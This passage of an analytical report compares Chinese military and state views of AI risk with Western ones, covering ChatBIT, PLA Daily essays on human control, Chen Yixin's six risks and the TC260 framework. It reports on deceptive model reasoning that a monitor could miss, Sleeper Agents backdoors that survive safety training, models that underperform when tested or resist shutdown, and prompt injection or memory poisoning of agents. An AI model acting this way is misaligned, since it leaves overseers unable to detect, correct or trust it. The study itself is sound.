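Other researchers have reused the scenarios. *DECOR* (2026), a paper on detecting deception, includes 600 human-labeled examples, each with a model's written reasoning and its final response. The annotators considered 284 of the responses (47%) deceptive, but only 237 of the pieces of reasoning (40%), so at least 47 deceptive responses followed reasoning that the annotators did not consider deceptive. A monitor that read only the reasoning could miss such cases.

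The rate also varied by subject, from 38% of responses in healthcare to 66% in entertainment. These figures come from scenarios designed to study deception, so they don't measure how often a model deceives people in ordinary use.

In a Beihang-led review, Guo and colleagues describe *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which models kept a hidden harmful behavior through several kinds of safety training. In some versions, the model also wrote private reasoning about how to deceive the people training it. Western researchers often discuss the study as evidence about models that might become deceptive without an attacker. Guo and colleagues classify it as a backdoor attack, alongside data-poisoning methods, and then describe a defense that greatly reduces the backdoor's success rate.

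The classification is reasonable, since Hubinger's team planted the behavior on purpose. But it leaves out the possibility that ordinary training could produce similar behavior without an attacker or a deliberately chosen trigger.

Resistance to correction gets less attention than deception. CNSafe and the TeleAI benchmark have no category for evading oversight, and neither team tested whether a model would accept being shut down or retrained. Both teams scored only the text of answers, so a model that disabled its own monitoring while giving acceptable answers would have passed.

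## Language models for the Chinese military's own use

When the PLA uses a language model, security has more to do with secrets, mistakes and responsibility than with the misuse of public chatbots by outsiders, which is the focus of most jailbreak research. The user is usually an officer with a security clearance, and a model that refused to discuss weapons would be useless. The model shouldn't leak classified information or produce false information that an officer acts on, an enemy shouldn't be able to corrupt its training data or the material it reads, and somebody has to be accountable for the orders.

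### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is a Chinese military model based on Llama, Meta's family of open models. A team that included researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences described it in a Chinese defense journal in March 2024. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) summarizes the results in English. The team wanted ChatBIT to answer military questions and help with open-source intelligence (intelligence from public material).

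The researchers started with Llama-13B, which has 13 billion weights. Cheung's article links it to Llama 2, but the other details it gives match the original Llama, which was released in early 2023 and trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments). The base model was therefore about a year old when the paper came out.

Retraining every weight takes a lot of computing power, so Chinese researchers often adapt Llama with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which a small team can manage. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model uses *W + AB*. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *A* is 5,000 by 8 and *B* is 8 by 5,000, so the researchers train only 80,000 numbers, or 0.3% as many.

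According to Cheung, Chinese researchers adapt Llama with material that includes records of military dialogue, classified documents and feedback from personnel. That list comes from an article about policing, so it is weak evidence about the material used to build ChatBIT.

ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE. Both count the words and phrases that a reply shares with a reference answer, so they measure wording more than accuracy. If the reference is "the laboratory works on drones", the false reply "the laboratory never works on drones" still contains every word of it.

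The team also gave examples in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, which Vicuna got wrong, and explained a metric for evaluating weapons in more depth. The researchers concluded that ChatBIT was ready for military question answering, situational analysis and operational support. Overlap scores and a few examples are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and none of these results show how ChatBIT performs when it is given false information or deliberately attacked.

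Other Chinese researchers have pointed out limits in Llama itself. A police college paper found Llama's training data too general for security work. The developers of Aiwu, a command system from the People's Armed Police, thought Llama had been trained on too little Chinese text.

Arms companies have also experimented with Llama 2. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used it to set the overall strategy for jamming enemy radar in a simulated air battle, while a separate learning program made moment-to-moment adjustments. This raised the simulation's reward scores by about 25% to 31%, but that doesn't show it would work against a real radar. Researchers at the ground weapons maker NORINCO studied Llama 2 as a way to control simulated troops in training exercises.

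Meta's license forbids military use of Llama, but Cheung considers the ban unenforceable, and Meta can't take back downloaded weights. Using a foreign model also poses a security risk to the PLA. LoRA leaves the original weights in place, so a backdoor in the base model could survive the adaptation, as the backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* study survived safety training. The PLA may now have less need to take this risk. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) mentions military robot dogs that run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

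### The People's Armed Police review

*Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of military uses. All five authors work at the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police in Xi'an, and four of them also co-wrote a paper on Aiwu. The five acknowledge grants from a People's Armed Police innovation program and a national social science fund. That is much stronger evidence of a military purpose than anything in the jailbreak surveys, which acknowledged only civilian grants.

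Gao and colleagues considered secrecy rules when choosing two example missions. In the first, Chinese forces try to keep a powerful enemy out of a region. The model extracts the enemy's movements and intentions from text and images, helps define the area, drafts a plan and suggests how to arrange forces. The second is earthquake relief. The model analyzes damage reports, plans the march to the epicenter and suggests how to divide the rescue work in the first 72 hours. Later it writes publicity material about the close bond between the army and the people, for use on visits to villagers' homes.

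Gao and colleagues also list uses by type of user. A model would help frontline commanders understand the battlefield, and help staff officers draft documents, do combat calculations and mark up maps. For strategic decision-makers, the review describes filling the internet with generated content that has a hidden political slant. Gao and colleagues present this kind of propaganda as a military application, although Jiang and colleagues, in the survey with a co-author from the nuclear weapons academy, treated it as a danger of language models.

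They didn't think anyone had got very far by 2024. They rated Palantir's military AI platform as immature and Scale AI's Donovan, another American system, as partly in use. Their own university's Aiwu was in development and pilot use. A Chinese company had announced a fourth system, Tianji, whose base models included Llama.

Gao and colleagues would use a language model only to break an order into parts and pass each part to a smaller, specialized program. They consider language models hard to interpret and incapable of planning complex missions or allocating military resources. Dividing the work this way should also make the system easier to check.

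The first problems they list concern data. Much military text is classified, formats vary, and units on separate networks cannot pool their data. Labeling it requires specialists. A model trained on too little of this text may misunderstand military terms or make things up. One remedy they suggest is retrieval, in which the model looks up documents before it answers. This can reduce fabrication, but anyone who can alter the documents can also alter the answers.

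Choosing a base model is hard because civilian benchmarks don't test military language. Some defense-affiliated researchers complain that civilian models don't have enough "military flavor" (军味). They want military experts to grade the models' answers over several rounds, using tests that resemble real combat and include security risks.

The researchers' main security concerns are leaks of classified information and bad advice to commanders. They also worry about the values that a base model picks up from public data. They recommend a model that runs offline on a controlled network, with traceable training data and regular checks of its output. They call such a model *anquan kekong*, a phrase that has a narrower meaning in this context, mostly that the military can run the model on its own network and supervise its output. They recognize that isolation could hurt performance, and the barriers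 that protect military data also make it harder to train on.

The review does not discuss jailbreaks or prompt injection. Leaving out jailbreaks makes some sense if every user has a clearance. The omission of prompt injection is harder to justify, because a staff assistant that summarizes emails and foreign websites reads text that an enemy may have written. An offline network does not prevent the attack once somebody has imported that text.

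"Human in the loop" (人在回路) is one of the review's keywords. Gao and colleagues mostly use it for people who help build and improve the model, such as experts who label data and commanders who rate its answers. The ratings guide later answers, and the team hopes the model will eventually improve itself this way. In debates about weapons, the phrase usually means that a person has to approve an attack. The model's output is advice, but Gao and colleagues don't specify when a person must approve the use of force.

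### Trust and data before ChatGPT

Many of these concerns are older than ChatGPT. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) searched CNKI for articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, read the 130 relevant ones, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. OpenAI released ChatGPT only a month before the end of that period, so the articles were mostly about drones, image recognition and command systems.

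PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59 articles, defense-industry researchers wrote 16, and academics outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 listed no affiliation or came from ministries and other companies. About two-thirds of the articles therefore should not be treated as the PLA's views, although more than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the arms industry or other government bodies.

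Authors can get into trouble for criticizing the PLA, so Bresnick also treated recommendations as evidence of weakness. A call for better sensors, for example, counted as a sign that existing ones fall short. This is reasonable in a censored system, but it could mean treating routine calls for progress as admissions of failure. Self-censorship could bias the sample in the opposite direction. Bresnick makes no claim about how much influence the authors have.

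The study gives 20 examples of doubts about whether current AI is trustworthy.

| Quality in doubt | Examples | One of the concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 8 | AI that can't explain itself is risky in nuclear command or early warning |
| Predictability | 4 | Unpredictable systems will cause more accidents |
| Reliability | 3 | Unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely |
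| Controllability | 2 | People may not be able to control AI completely |
| Robustness and security | 2 | Altered inputs can deceive neural networks |
| Bias | 1 | Image recognition may be biased |

These are illustrations, not a full count, but doubts about understanding and predicting the machine clearly outnumber doubts about controlling it.

Another common complaint was a lack of data. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data for training models. Exercises are smaller and less intense than war, and simulations are slow and expensive. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military records were still on paper. Even data from a real battle could be hard to label, because the enemy would try to deceive whoever collected it.

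The researchers also expected enemies to attack AI systems by contaminating training data, tampering with algorithms or seizing control. Larger datasets increased the risk because there was more to protect. Some feared that a military could never be sure whether an enemy was already inside its network, and that fast cyberattacks could start or escalate a war. They proposed networks that keep working when damaged, "zero-trust" systems that don't assume any user or device is safe, and blockchain records to prevent tampering. These are sensible protections for a network, but they wouldn't catch a false document that arrived through an approved channel.

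Despite these concerns, which Bresnick compares to the US military's, the writers generally seemed to favor developing military AI. They saw it as China's best chance of catching up with or overtaking the United States.

### Flattery, false reports and polluted data

By 2026, PLA writers were discussing faults typical of language models. In June, an article in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, warned about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. According to *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026), the article attributed the problem to training methods and human feedback. The article warned that a sycophantic model might confirm a commander's prejudices, distort assessments and ignore alternatives, which would make miscalculations, losses and collateral damage more likely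 when such models are used in command, intelligence and wargaming.

This is a problem for the self-improvement Gao and colleagues hope for. Commanders may give higher ratings to plans that resemble their own, and a model trained on those ratings would tend to produce such plans. Rating the advice after an exercise, when the outcome is known, would probably be safer.

Feng (2026), in the *Global Times* article *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, relays a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026. An intelligence report had wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts, and then used AI to write the report. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake.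 No attacker was involved, and a jailbreak filter would not have prevented the mistake. Shen Yi, a civilian at Fudan University, told the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that AI's advantages become risks when speed takes precedence over verification.

*在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* (roughly "Controlling AI While Embracing It"), an essay by Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan published in *PLA Daily* in December 2026, gives more attention to deliberate deception. It warns that a constantly updated map may give commanders a false sense of seeing everything, and that deepfakes, polluted data and tricks that fool algorithms can thicken the fog of war. Sun and Li advise commanders to cross-check information from different sources and stay skeptical. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, a November article in the same newspaper, also warns that AI has hidden uncertainty at every stage of command rather than removing it.

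The advice to cross-check information is hard to follow in a hurry. In June, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao, in *辩证看待精确指挥*, told commanders not to wait for complete and perfectly clear information, because they might miss a brief opportunity. But a commander who acts quickly will sometimes act on a fake. The two essays describe both dangers well but don't give a rule for choosing between them.

### Control or autonomy?

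These warnings suggest that PLA authors want control more than autonomy, and there is good evidence for this. Sun and Li call the human commander the last and most important "gate" (闸门) in a decision. They say people should step in at once and take back authority if a system's orders conflict with the operational plan. They also fear that units acting on their own could break the rules of engagement or cross political red lines. They treat delegating power as a means and keeping control of it as the "bottom line". Another December article, *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, describes human wisdom as irreplaceable in decisions about war and links it to bearing the ultimate responsibility.

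Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, measured how common this message is by searching more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of keywords. The number of articles that explicitly gave human commanders the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

Much of that increase reflects more writing about AI. AI-related articles rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so articles about commanders' authority went from the equivalent of 4.7% of AI coverage to 6.1%. Articles that linked AI to command roughly tripled, close to the 3.4-fold rise in statements about authority.

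Keyword counts can also mislead: Lim counted the phrase "human-in-the-loop", which in the People's Armed Police review mostly refers to labeling data and rating answers. Lim presents the counts as a measure of how often *PLA Daily* frames the issue in a certain way rather than as a close reading of every article. Because everything in the newspaper needs official approval, Lim treats its message as evidence of the institution's commitments, not of officers' private beliefs.

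Lim also offers a political explanation, which is that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes AI will help make up for them. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone, including the last two with substantial operational experience. If Lim is right, "control" is partly about the Party's hold over its own generals. But a count of newspaper phrases is weak evidence of Xi's motives.

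There is also plenty of evidence that PLA authors want AI to have more autonomy. In an August 2026 article in *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese defense journal, the head of the Army Engineering University called for algorithms to create the best plans and for AI to automate decisions in real time, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (Sizov, 2026). The university also produced the black-box jailbreak survey. A month before the article, Xi had called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology.

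In November, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, praised algorithms that analyze the battlefield in seconds or even milliseconds. People would make the qualitative judgments while machines did the calculations. Soldiers, drones and command posts would form a network whose members could observe and assess threats without waiting for orders. If an enemy destroyed a command post, the rest of the network could keep operating.

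The most detailed case for autonomy appeared in *PLA Daily* on the same day as Sun and Li's warning. In *管窥智能化作战管理内在机理*, Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin describe a system that publishes a list of targets, with a common scale of value and a limit on acceptable cost, instead of having commanders assign each target to a particular unit. Each unit weighs its condition, the cost of moving and its chances of survival, then compares its result with the other units' results. The best-suited unit claims the target. If the enemy destroys that unit, another takes its place.

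Even in this system, the commander's intent and fixed constraints, such as boundaries on movement, come first. Units can change their tactics within those limits, and the system reorganizes other units only if a local problem threatens the wider mission.

PLA authors generally want people to set the goals and limits of an operation, and many want machines to have a good deal of freedom within those limits. The claim that they want control more than autonomy is therefore only partly right. They differ more over how wide the limits should be. Sun and Li want commanders to keep intervening in major actions and at key points, while Zhang Long and colleagues rely more on limits set in advance.

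Speed makes human review harder. Yuan, who reviewed Chinese writing on military AI with a focus on nuclear weapons, found some analysts who valued AI because it speeds up decisions and others who feared it for the same reason. If a system recommends 60 attacks an hour and an officer needs five minutes to check each one, the officer can check 12, and the other 48 must wait or go ahead unchecked. Giving the commander the final say doesn't settle whether they wait. Sun and Li want people to intervene when a recommendation conflicts with the plan, but a flattering model would tend to agree with the plan, and a skilled enemy would try to make false data fit it.

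Autonomous units can also share a weakness. Zhang Long and colleagues propose giving every unit, before a battle, the same tactical knowledge and way of reasoning, so that units that lose contact still reach similar conclusions. But an enemy who poisoned the shared knowledge, or found one deception that worked, could mislead the whole force at once. Wu's endogenous security relies on the opposite principle, that components should differ so that one trick won't fool them all.

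## The Ministry of State Security and the national AI safety framework

On September 13, 2026, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published an article on the risks of AI by Chen Yixin. As minister of state security, Chen runs China's civilian intelligence service. A day later, TC260, the standards committee whose vocabulary appears throughout Chinese writing on AI risk, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

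The timing was probably routine. Chen also wrote an article for a CAC magazine in September 2025 (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*), and it came out a day after version 2.0 of the framework. Both times, the article and the framework release coincided with National Cybersecurity Week, when Chinese agencies publish a lot about cybersecurity.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

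Caixin gives the article's Chinese title as 《全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展》. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates the first half as "Comprehensively Build a Strong Security Barrier for Artificial Intelligence". The Chinese finance site 金融界 reprinted the six risks in *中国国家安全部部长:人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

Chen's article puts political security first among the dangers of AI. He describes hostile forces that use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumors cheaply and in bulk. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, translates Chen as saying that this is "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". All three phrases refer to the Party's hold on power and on ideas. Party doctrine treats political security as the foundation of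 every other kind, so a state security minister would probably put it first in an article on any technology. The order is therefore weak evidence of how Chen ranks the dangers of AI.

To show the scale of the problem, Chen reports that by June 2026 more than 500 million people in China used AI products and the country's models processed over 140 trillion tokens a day. That is roughly 280,000 tokens per user, far more than most people read or type in a day, so businesses and automated agents must account for much of the traffic.

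Chen next discusses cyberattacks, citing two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of technology that finds software flaws and builds malware much faster than before. Chen expects a phase of "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI", with serious risks for China's critical infrastructure. Martin points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

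The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, gave a similar warning in June. By mid-September, reports of software vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but cyberattacks had not risen to match. Chen did not discuss China's own offensive operations, which Beijing routinely denies. A few days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security software.

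Most papers from Chinese defense-affiliated universities treat the model as the target of an attack, while Chen treats it as the attacker's tool. Better refusal training would only partly solve that problem, since a government with privileged access to a model might not need to jailbreak it.

The third risk is espionage and leaks. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect and analyze data on China, and Chinese users paste sensitive information into foreign AI products. Chen also criticizes open-source agent tools such as one nicknamed "Lobster" (龙虾), which became popular in early 2026. Outsiders could use such tools to control users' devices remotely or obtain their data.

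Chen's fourth risk is that AI will make technological development more unequal. Chen writes that certain countries, which are not named, use trade blacklists, technology controls, monopolies over standards and closed-source ecosystems to hold others back in the name of national security. Chen objects to foreign companies keeping their technology closed but also, under the previous risk, to Chinese users sending data to foreign products. Wider access to American models would ease the first complaint and worsen the second. Open models that run inside China would address both, although the "Lobster" example shows that open software has security problems too.

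In the 2025 article, which was about cybersecurity generally, Chen called foreign suppression of China's cyber industry the greatest external risk. A year later, he placed it after propaganda, hacking and spying, possibly because he was writing about a different subject.

The fifth risk, to "social governance", covers concerns that are also common in Western reports on AI ethics. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify bias, companies can misuse personal information, responsibility for automated decisions is unclear, and the law lags behind the technology.

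The last is military. Chen uses the US and Israeli war with Iran as an example of AI moving from a supporting role to a key one in merging intelligence, identifying targets and shaping opinion. Chen argues that whoever has the algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative. Chen does not mention accidents, false reports or flattering advice, all of which worried writers in *PLA Daily* that same year.

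Chen's six risks do not include an AI system resisting or escaping its operators, and Chen does not mention jailbreaks in discussing them. These omissions don't show that the ministry dismisses either danger. The article also discusses eight aspects of Xi Jinping's statements on AI, and Xi has spoken plainly about human control.

### What the ministry wants done

Chen called for stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, faster legislation and a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen also wanted more research on the basic principles of AI and on chips and software. Reviews and monitoring could reduce several of the six risks. Research on domestic chips mainly addresses the fourth and would do little about deepfakes or a badly secured agent.

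The ministry had already taken up one technical subject, the quality of training data. In August 2025 it warned on its WeChat account about false information, invented stories and biased viewpoints in that data. Zou (2025) summarized the warning in English in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*. The warning covers more than data poisoning, which requires an attacker. A model can also pick up falsehoods from careless websites, even if nobody planted them, and "biased viewpoints" could cover political opinions as well as prejudice.

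CAICT's 2025 report, which has a police ministry co-author and cites Western sources on jailbreaks, is closer to the academic literature. The police and intelligence ministries are separate, so the report is not evidence of what Chen's staff read. It does show that a police-affiliated author can use foreign research as ordinary technical knowledge, without treating it as suspect because of its origin.

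### Three versions of the framework

TC260 works under CAC's guidance and includes outside experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. China's national computer emergency response center, CNCERT, organized the drafting of version 2.0, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology center for version 3.0, along with research institutes and companies not named in the release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). None of the three named organizations belongs to the PLA or to Chen's ministry, so the framework is best read as the internet regulator's view of AI risk.

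| Version | Released | Main classes of risk | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 9, 2024 | Inherent, application | n/a |
| 2.0 | September 15, 2025 | Inherent, application, derived | Principles for grading risks and for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | September 14, 2026 | Inherent, application, derived | Separate entries for agents and for robots |

Inherent (or "endogenous") risks come from flaws in the model, its data or the computers it runs on, and application risks come from how people use the model. Derived risks cover wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, and the possibility that AI escapes human control. The official English version of 3.0 translates the Chinese word for this class, 衍生, as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

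Version 2.0 kept the first version's structure but added detail and a way to grade risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In version 3.0, the grade depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. The same model could therefore rate as low risk in a small shop's chatbot and high risk in a power station's control room.

The biggest change in version 3.0 is the attention to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change to the state broadcaster in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理,再升级!* (2026). Wen said that models moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks at the end of 2025, and that an agent's online actions can now have physical effects.

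TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four groups. An agent may have too many permissions, or somebody may steal its credentials. It may misunderstand its task, or an attacker may change its goal. The tools it calls may return false data. Its memory may store something it shouldn't, or an attacker may corrupt it. For example, if a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, a false invoice in the agent's memory could make it pay the wrong account every month, even if nobody jailbreaks the model and all its written answers look fine.

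The framework is guidance, so ignoring it does not itself break the law. Wen told CCTV News that regulators can still judge companies against it during inspections, which gives companies a practical reason to follow it. Separate, binding rules already require AI services for the public to go through a government security review and register before launch.

Officials from the drafting bodies were fairly open about gaps. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, of CAC's data and technology center, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of guardrails. All three are among the main subjects of the attack surveys from defense-affiliated institutions. Li Yangchun, of the cyberspace academy, described a system in which companies test themselves, outside organizations verify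 the results, and regulators make spot checks. If Wang is right about the state of testing, much of that system does not exist yet.

### Jailbreaks, weapons and cyberattacks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* has covered attacks on models since its first version (2024). In that version, the nearest entry to jailbreaks is about adversarial attacks, in which altered inputs cause errors, as when a self-driving car misreads an altered road sign. By version 3.0, the entry on injection attacks describes inputs that get a model past its guardrails, which is a much better fit for a chatbot that gives a banned answer.

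Version 1.0 also listed weapons misuse, as an application risk. TC260 feared that AI could help people without expert training design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Version 2.0 explains more specifically that training data contain some of the basic theory, and that a model able to search for more could give extremists and terrorists the knowledge they lack. Western AI companies test for much the same danger. The threat comes from people outside any government, and neither the United States nor China has much reason to want them to succeed.

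The entries on cyberattacks in version 3.0 overlap with Chen's second risk. TC260 expects AI to lower the skill needed for an attack, since a person could request a complicated one in everyday language. It also expects defenses based on fixed rules to fail and countries' abilities to become more unequal. Unlike Chen's list, version 3.0 also includes attacks that no person intended. An agent with a legitimate task might break the rules to finish it and attack another system on its own. TC260 mentions research and tests in which advanced models repeatedly carried out simulated multi-step attacks.

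The two accounts of cyber risk therefore lead to different defenses. If the danger is a hostile state with a powerful model, China needs stronger networks and its own models. If a Chinese company's agent could start an attack while doing its job, the company also needs better isolation, better monitoring and a working off switch, regardless of the agent's national origin.

### What "loss of control" means

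Western definitions of loss of control are fairly similar. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries under a Canadian chair, Yoshua Bengio, defines it more narrowly, as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A model that disables one shutdown script would arguably meet the European definition but not the international one, since an engineer could still unplug the machine.

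The Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), has a wider range. It is an everyday word that can describe a skidding car. TC260 uses it or related phrases for at least four things:

| Version | What gets out of control | Closest English idea |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Misuse or proliferation |
| 3.0 | A single robot in a warehouse or a fleet | Malfunction |
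| 3.0 | The behavior of an agent | Anything from a mistake to deliberate evasion |
| All three | AI that escapes human control altogether | Loss of control |

Counting uses of *shikong* in Chinese policy documents would therefore overstate how often officials discuss what Western researchers mean by "loss of control". The phrase 脱离人类控制 ("escape human control") is a better indicator because it refers explicitly to humans losing control.

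In the last row of the table, TC260 and Western researchers clearly have the same scenario in mind. Version 1.0 of the framework already described AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from humans, but listed this future risk under ethics, far from the entries on faulty models. Version 3.0 still classes escape from human control as a derived risk. It also lists related behavior, such as deceiving testers and refusing instructions, among the inherent risks of models, and treats such behavior as a fault that an engineer might find in a current product.

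In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 says it sees signs that models are starting to improve themselves at an accelerating pace. Western researchers usually call this recursive self-improvement, and the Chinese phrase, 自我递归提升, is almost a literal equivalent. TC260 thinks people need to watch whether the pace and direction of AI will exceed their ability to foresee and control it.

The language also has Xi's support. On July 17, 2026, he told the World AI Conference that AI should be a trusted tool and must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). TC260 copied a long sentence from that speech almost word for word into its fifth principle, on preventing loss of control. This is good evidence that the subject is politically safe to work on, but weaker evidence that TC260 independently agrees with Xi, since a committee under a Chinese regulator would be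 unlikely to contradict him.

The phrase "human control" does not specify which humans. Western definitions usually refer to a developer, a user or people in general. Xi and TC260 also refer to humans in general, but they attach the phrase to a system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, most of which the state would run. The Chinese and Western vocabularies agree more on loss of control than on control itself. For example, a Chinese regulator would probably not call a model *shikong* for writing about banned subjects at its user's request, but would still consider it insufficiently *kekong* ("controllable").

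Later official commentary has kept both ideas together. In a December 2026 *People's Daily* essay, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, lists loss of control over a system as a derived risk, alongside malicious abuse. For high-risk systems, Zhang wants special monitoring, auditable records, and a human backstop. Zhang doesn't explain what loss of control would look like, so the essay could apply equally to a malfunctioning trading program or an AI that resists shutdown.

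Chinese institutions also differ over how urgent the problem is. Concordia AI has reported on an expert at a national security think tank who warned about loss of control, and on a state-affiliated report that ranked it a medium-to-low priority. These descriptions are too broad to show how much official authority either view has. A national security think tank may answer to an intelligence ministry or to a university, and thousands of Chinese organizations have some state affiliation. The two views could be compatible, because someone can consider a danger severe but distant and still give priority to fraud or data leaks this year.

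### Catastrophe, censorship and self-reliance

Some readers take the official language at face value, as a sign that Chinese leaders fear a catastrophe. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) presents Chinese policymakers as having prepared for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers had warned about. More skeptical readers think the language mostly serves the older goals of control over speech and independence from foreign suppliers.

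The technical detail in version 3.0 supports the first reading. Neither a censor nor a chip company gains much from a passage on models that underperform when they detect a test. TC260 also wants research on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, and it lists threats to human survival alongside threats to national security. Several entries also reflect badly on Chinese developers, since insufficient alignment training and weak isolation are problems for DeepSeek and Alibaba as much as for OpenAI, whereas propaganda would probably have blamed foreigners more.

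There is also plenty of evidence for the second reading. TC260 worries that injection attacks will produce illegal information, which in China includes political speech. It warns that bad training data can interfere with a model's alignment to values, but doesn't specify whose values it means. It lists foreign export controls alongside hallucination as an inherent risk. Chen's article goes much further in this direction, putting ideology first and including a demand for domestic chips among its remedies.

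Chinese officials also use "national security" somewhat inconsistently. Xinhua reports that in the July speech, Xi called on countries to oppose stretching the concept in AI and putting their own security above that of others. He was probably criticizing American export controls. Two months later, Chen published an article on AI and national security that covered rumors, personal data, industrial competition and gaps in the law. Washington could fairly say that this stretches the concept too. Both governments often describe their own controls as security measures and accuse the other of obstruction.

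Many policies would serve both purposes. Chen's supervision platform could detect an agent copying itself to new servers, but also find people who spread political rumors. Zhang's audit records would help investigators find the cause of an accident or identify a dissident. Domestic chips would protect China from a cutoff and let it keep a more complete record of who trains large models. An observer who knew that an official sincerely feared catastrophe still wouldn't know how the official would use the powers that the fear justified.

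The rules the state enforces are better evidence of its priorities than its officials' writings, and so far they support the skeptics. China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI cover content, and the TC260 standard behind Beihang's CNSafe test has no category for a model that evades oversight. The strongest passages on loss of control are in a nonbinding framework.

However, new hazards often appear in guidance before they appear in law, and version 3.0 was less than three months old in early December 2026. Its drafters also have few tests they could require, because of the gaps Wang described. CAC would give much stronger evidence of concern about catastrophe if it refused to register a Chinese model because the model resisted shutdown, or if it required developers to report such behavior. Such a refusal would cost a Chinese company money without helping censorship or the supply of chips.

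## How the framing compares with Western research

A jailbreak survey from a PLA university and a paper on deceptive models from an American AI company differ in at least their country and type of institution, since one comes from a military and the other from a business. If they describe the danger differently, either difference could be the reason. It is fairer to compare military researchers in China with those in the West, and to do the same for civilian institutes.

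### Western military papers

The closest Western counterpart to the People's Armed Police review comes from the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school. In the 2025 conference paper *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*, Yorkman and Reith survey the risks of language models that the Department of Defense would use for its own work.

The Chinese researchers divide the risks into weaknesses in the model (leaks, bias and false information) and outside attacks (hostile prompts and poisoned training data). For example, an enemy might manipulate a model into writing a convincing but false intelligence report, or plant a backdoor to use later. The researchers' remedies include human review, retrieval from verified documents, training in an isolated environment, and software that monitors the model's replies for anything unusual.

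The People's Armed Police team wanted many of the same things, and both teams found civilian methods a poor fit for military language. Yorkman and Reith say adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist hostile inputs by exposing it to them, often misses the complexities of military data. They also think monitoring software is often too slow for a critical mission and many of the department's computers are too old for modern AI. Unlike the Chinese team, they include a section on hostile prompts.

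They define misalignment unusually, as a kind of misinformation in which a model's answers "diverge from the values or operational requirements of the deploying organization", even if the answers are true. A model doesn't have to resist its operators to meet this definition. A model that summarized a report accurately but ignored Pentagon guidelines would be misaligned, as would a Chinese model that gave a true answer on a banned subject.

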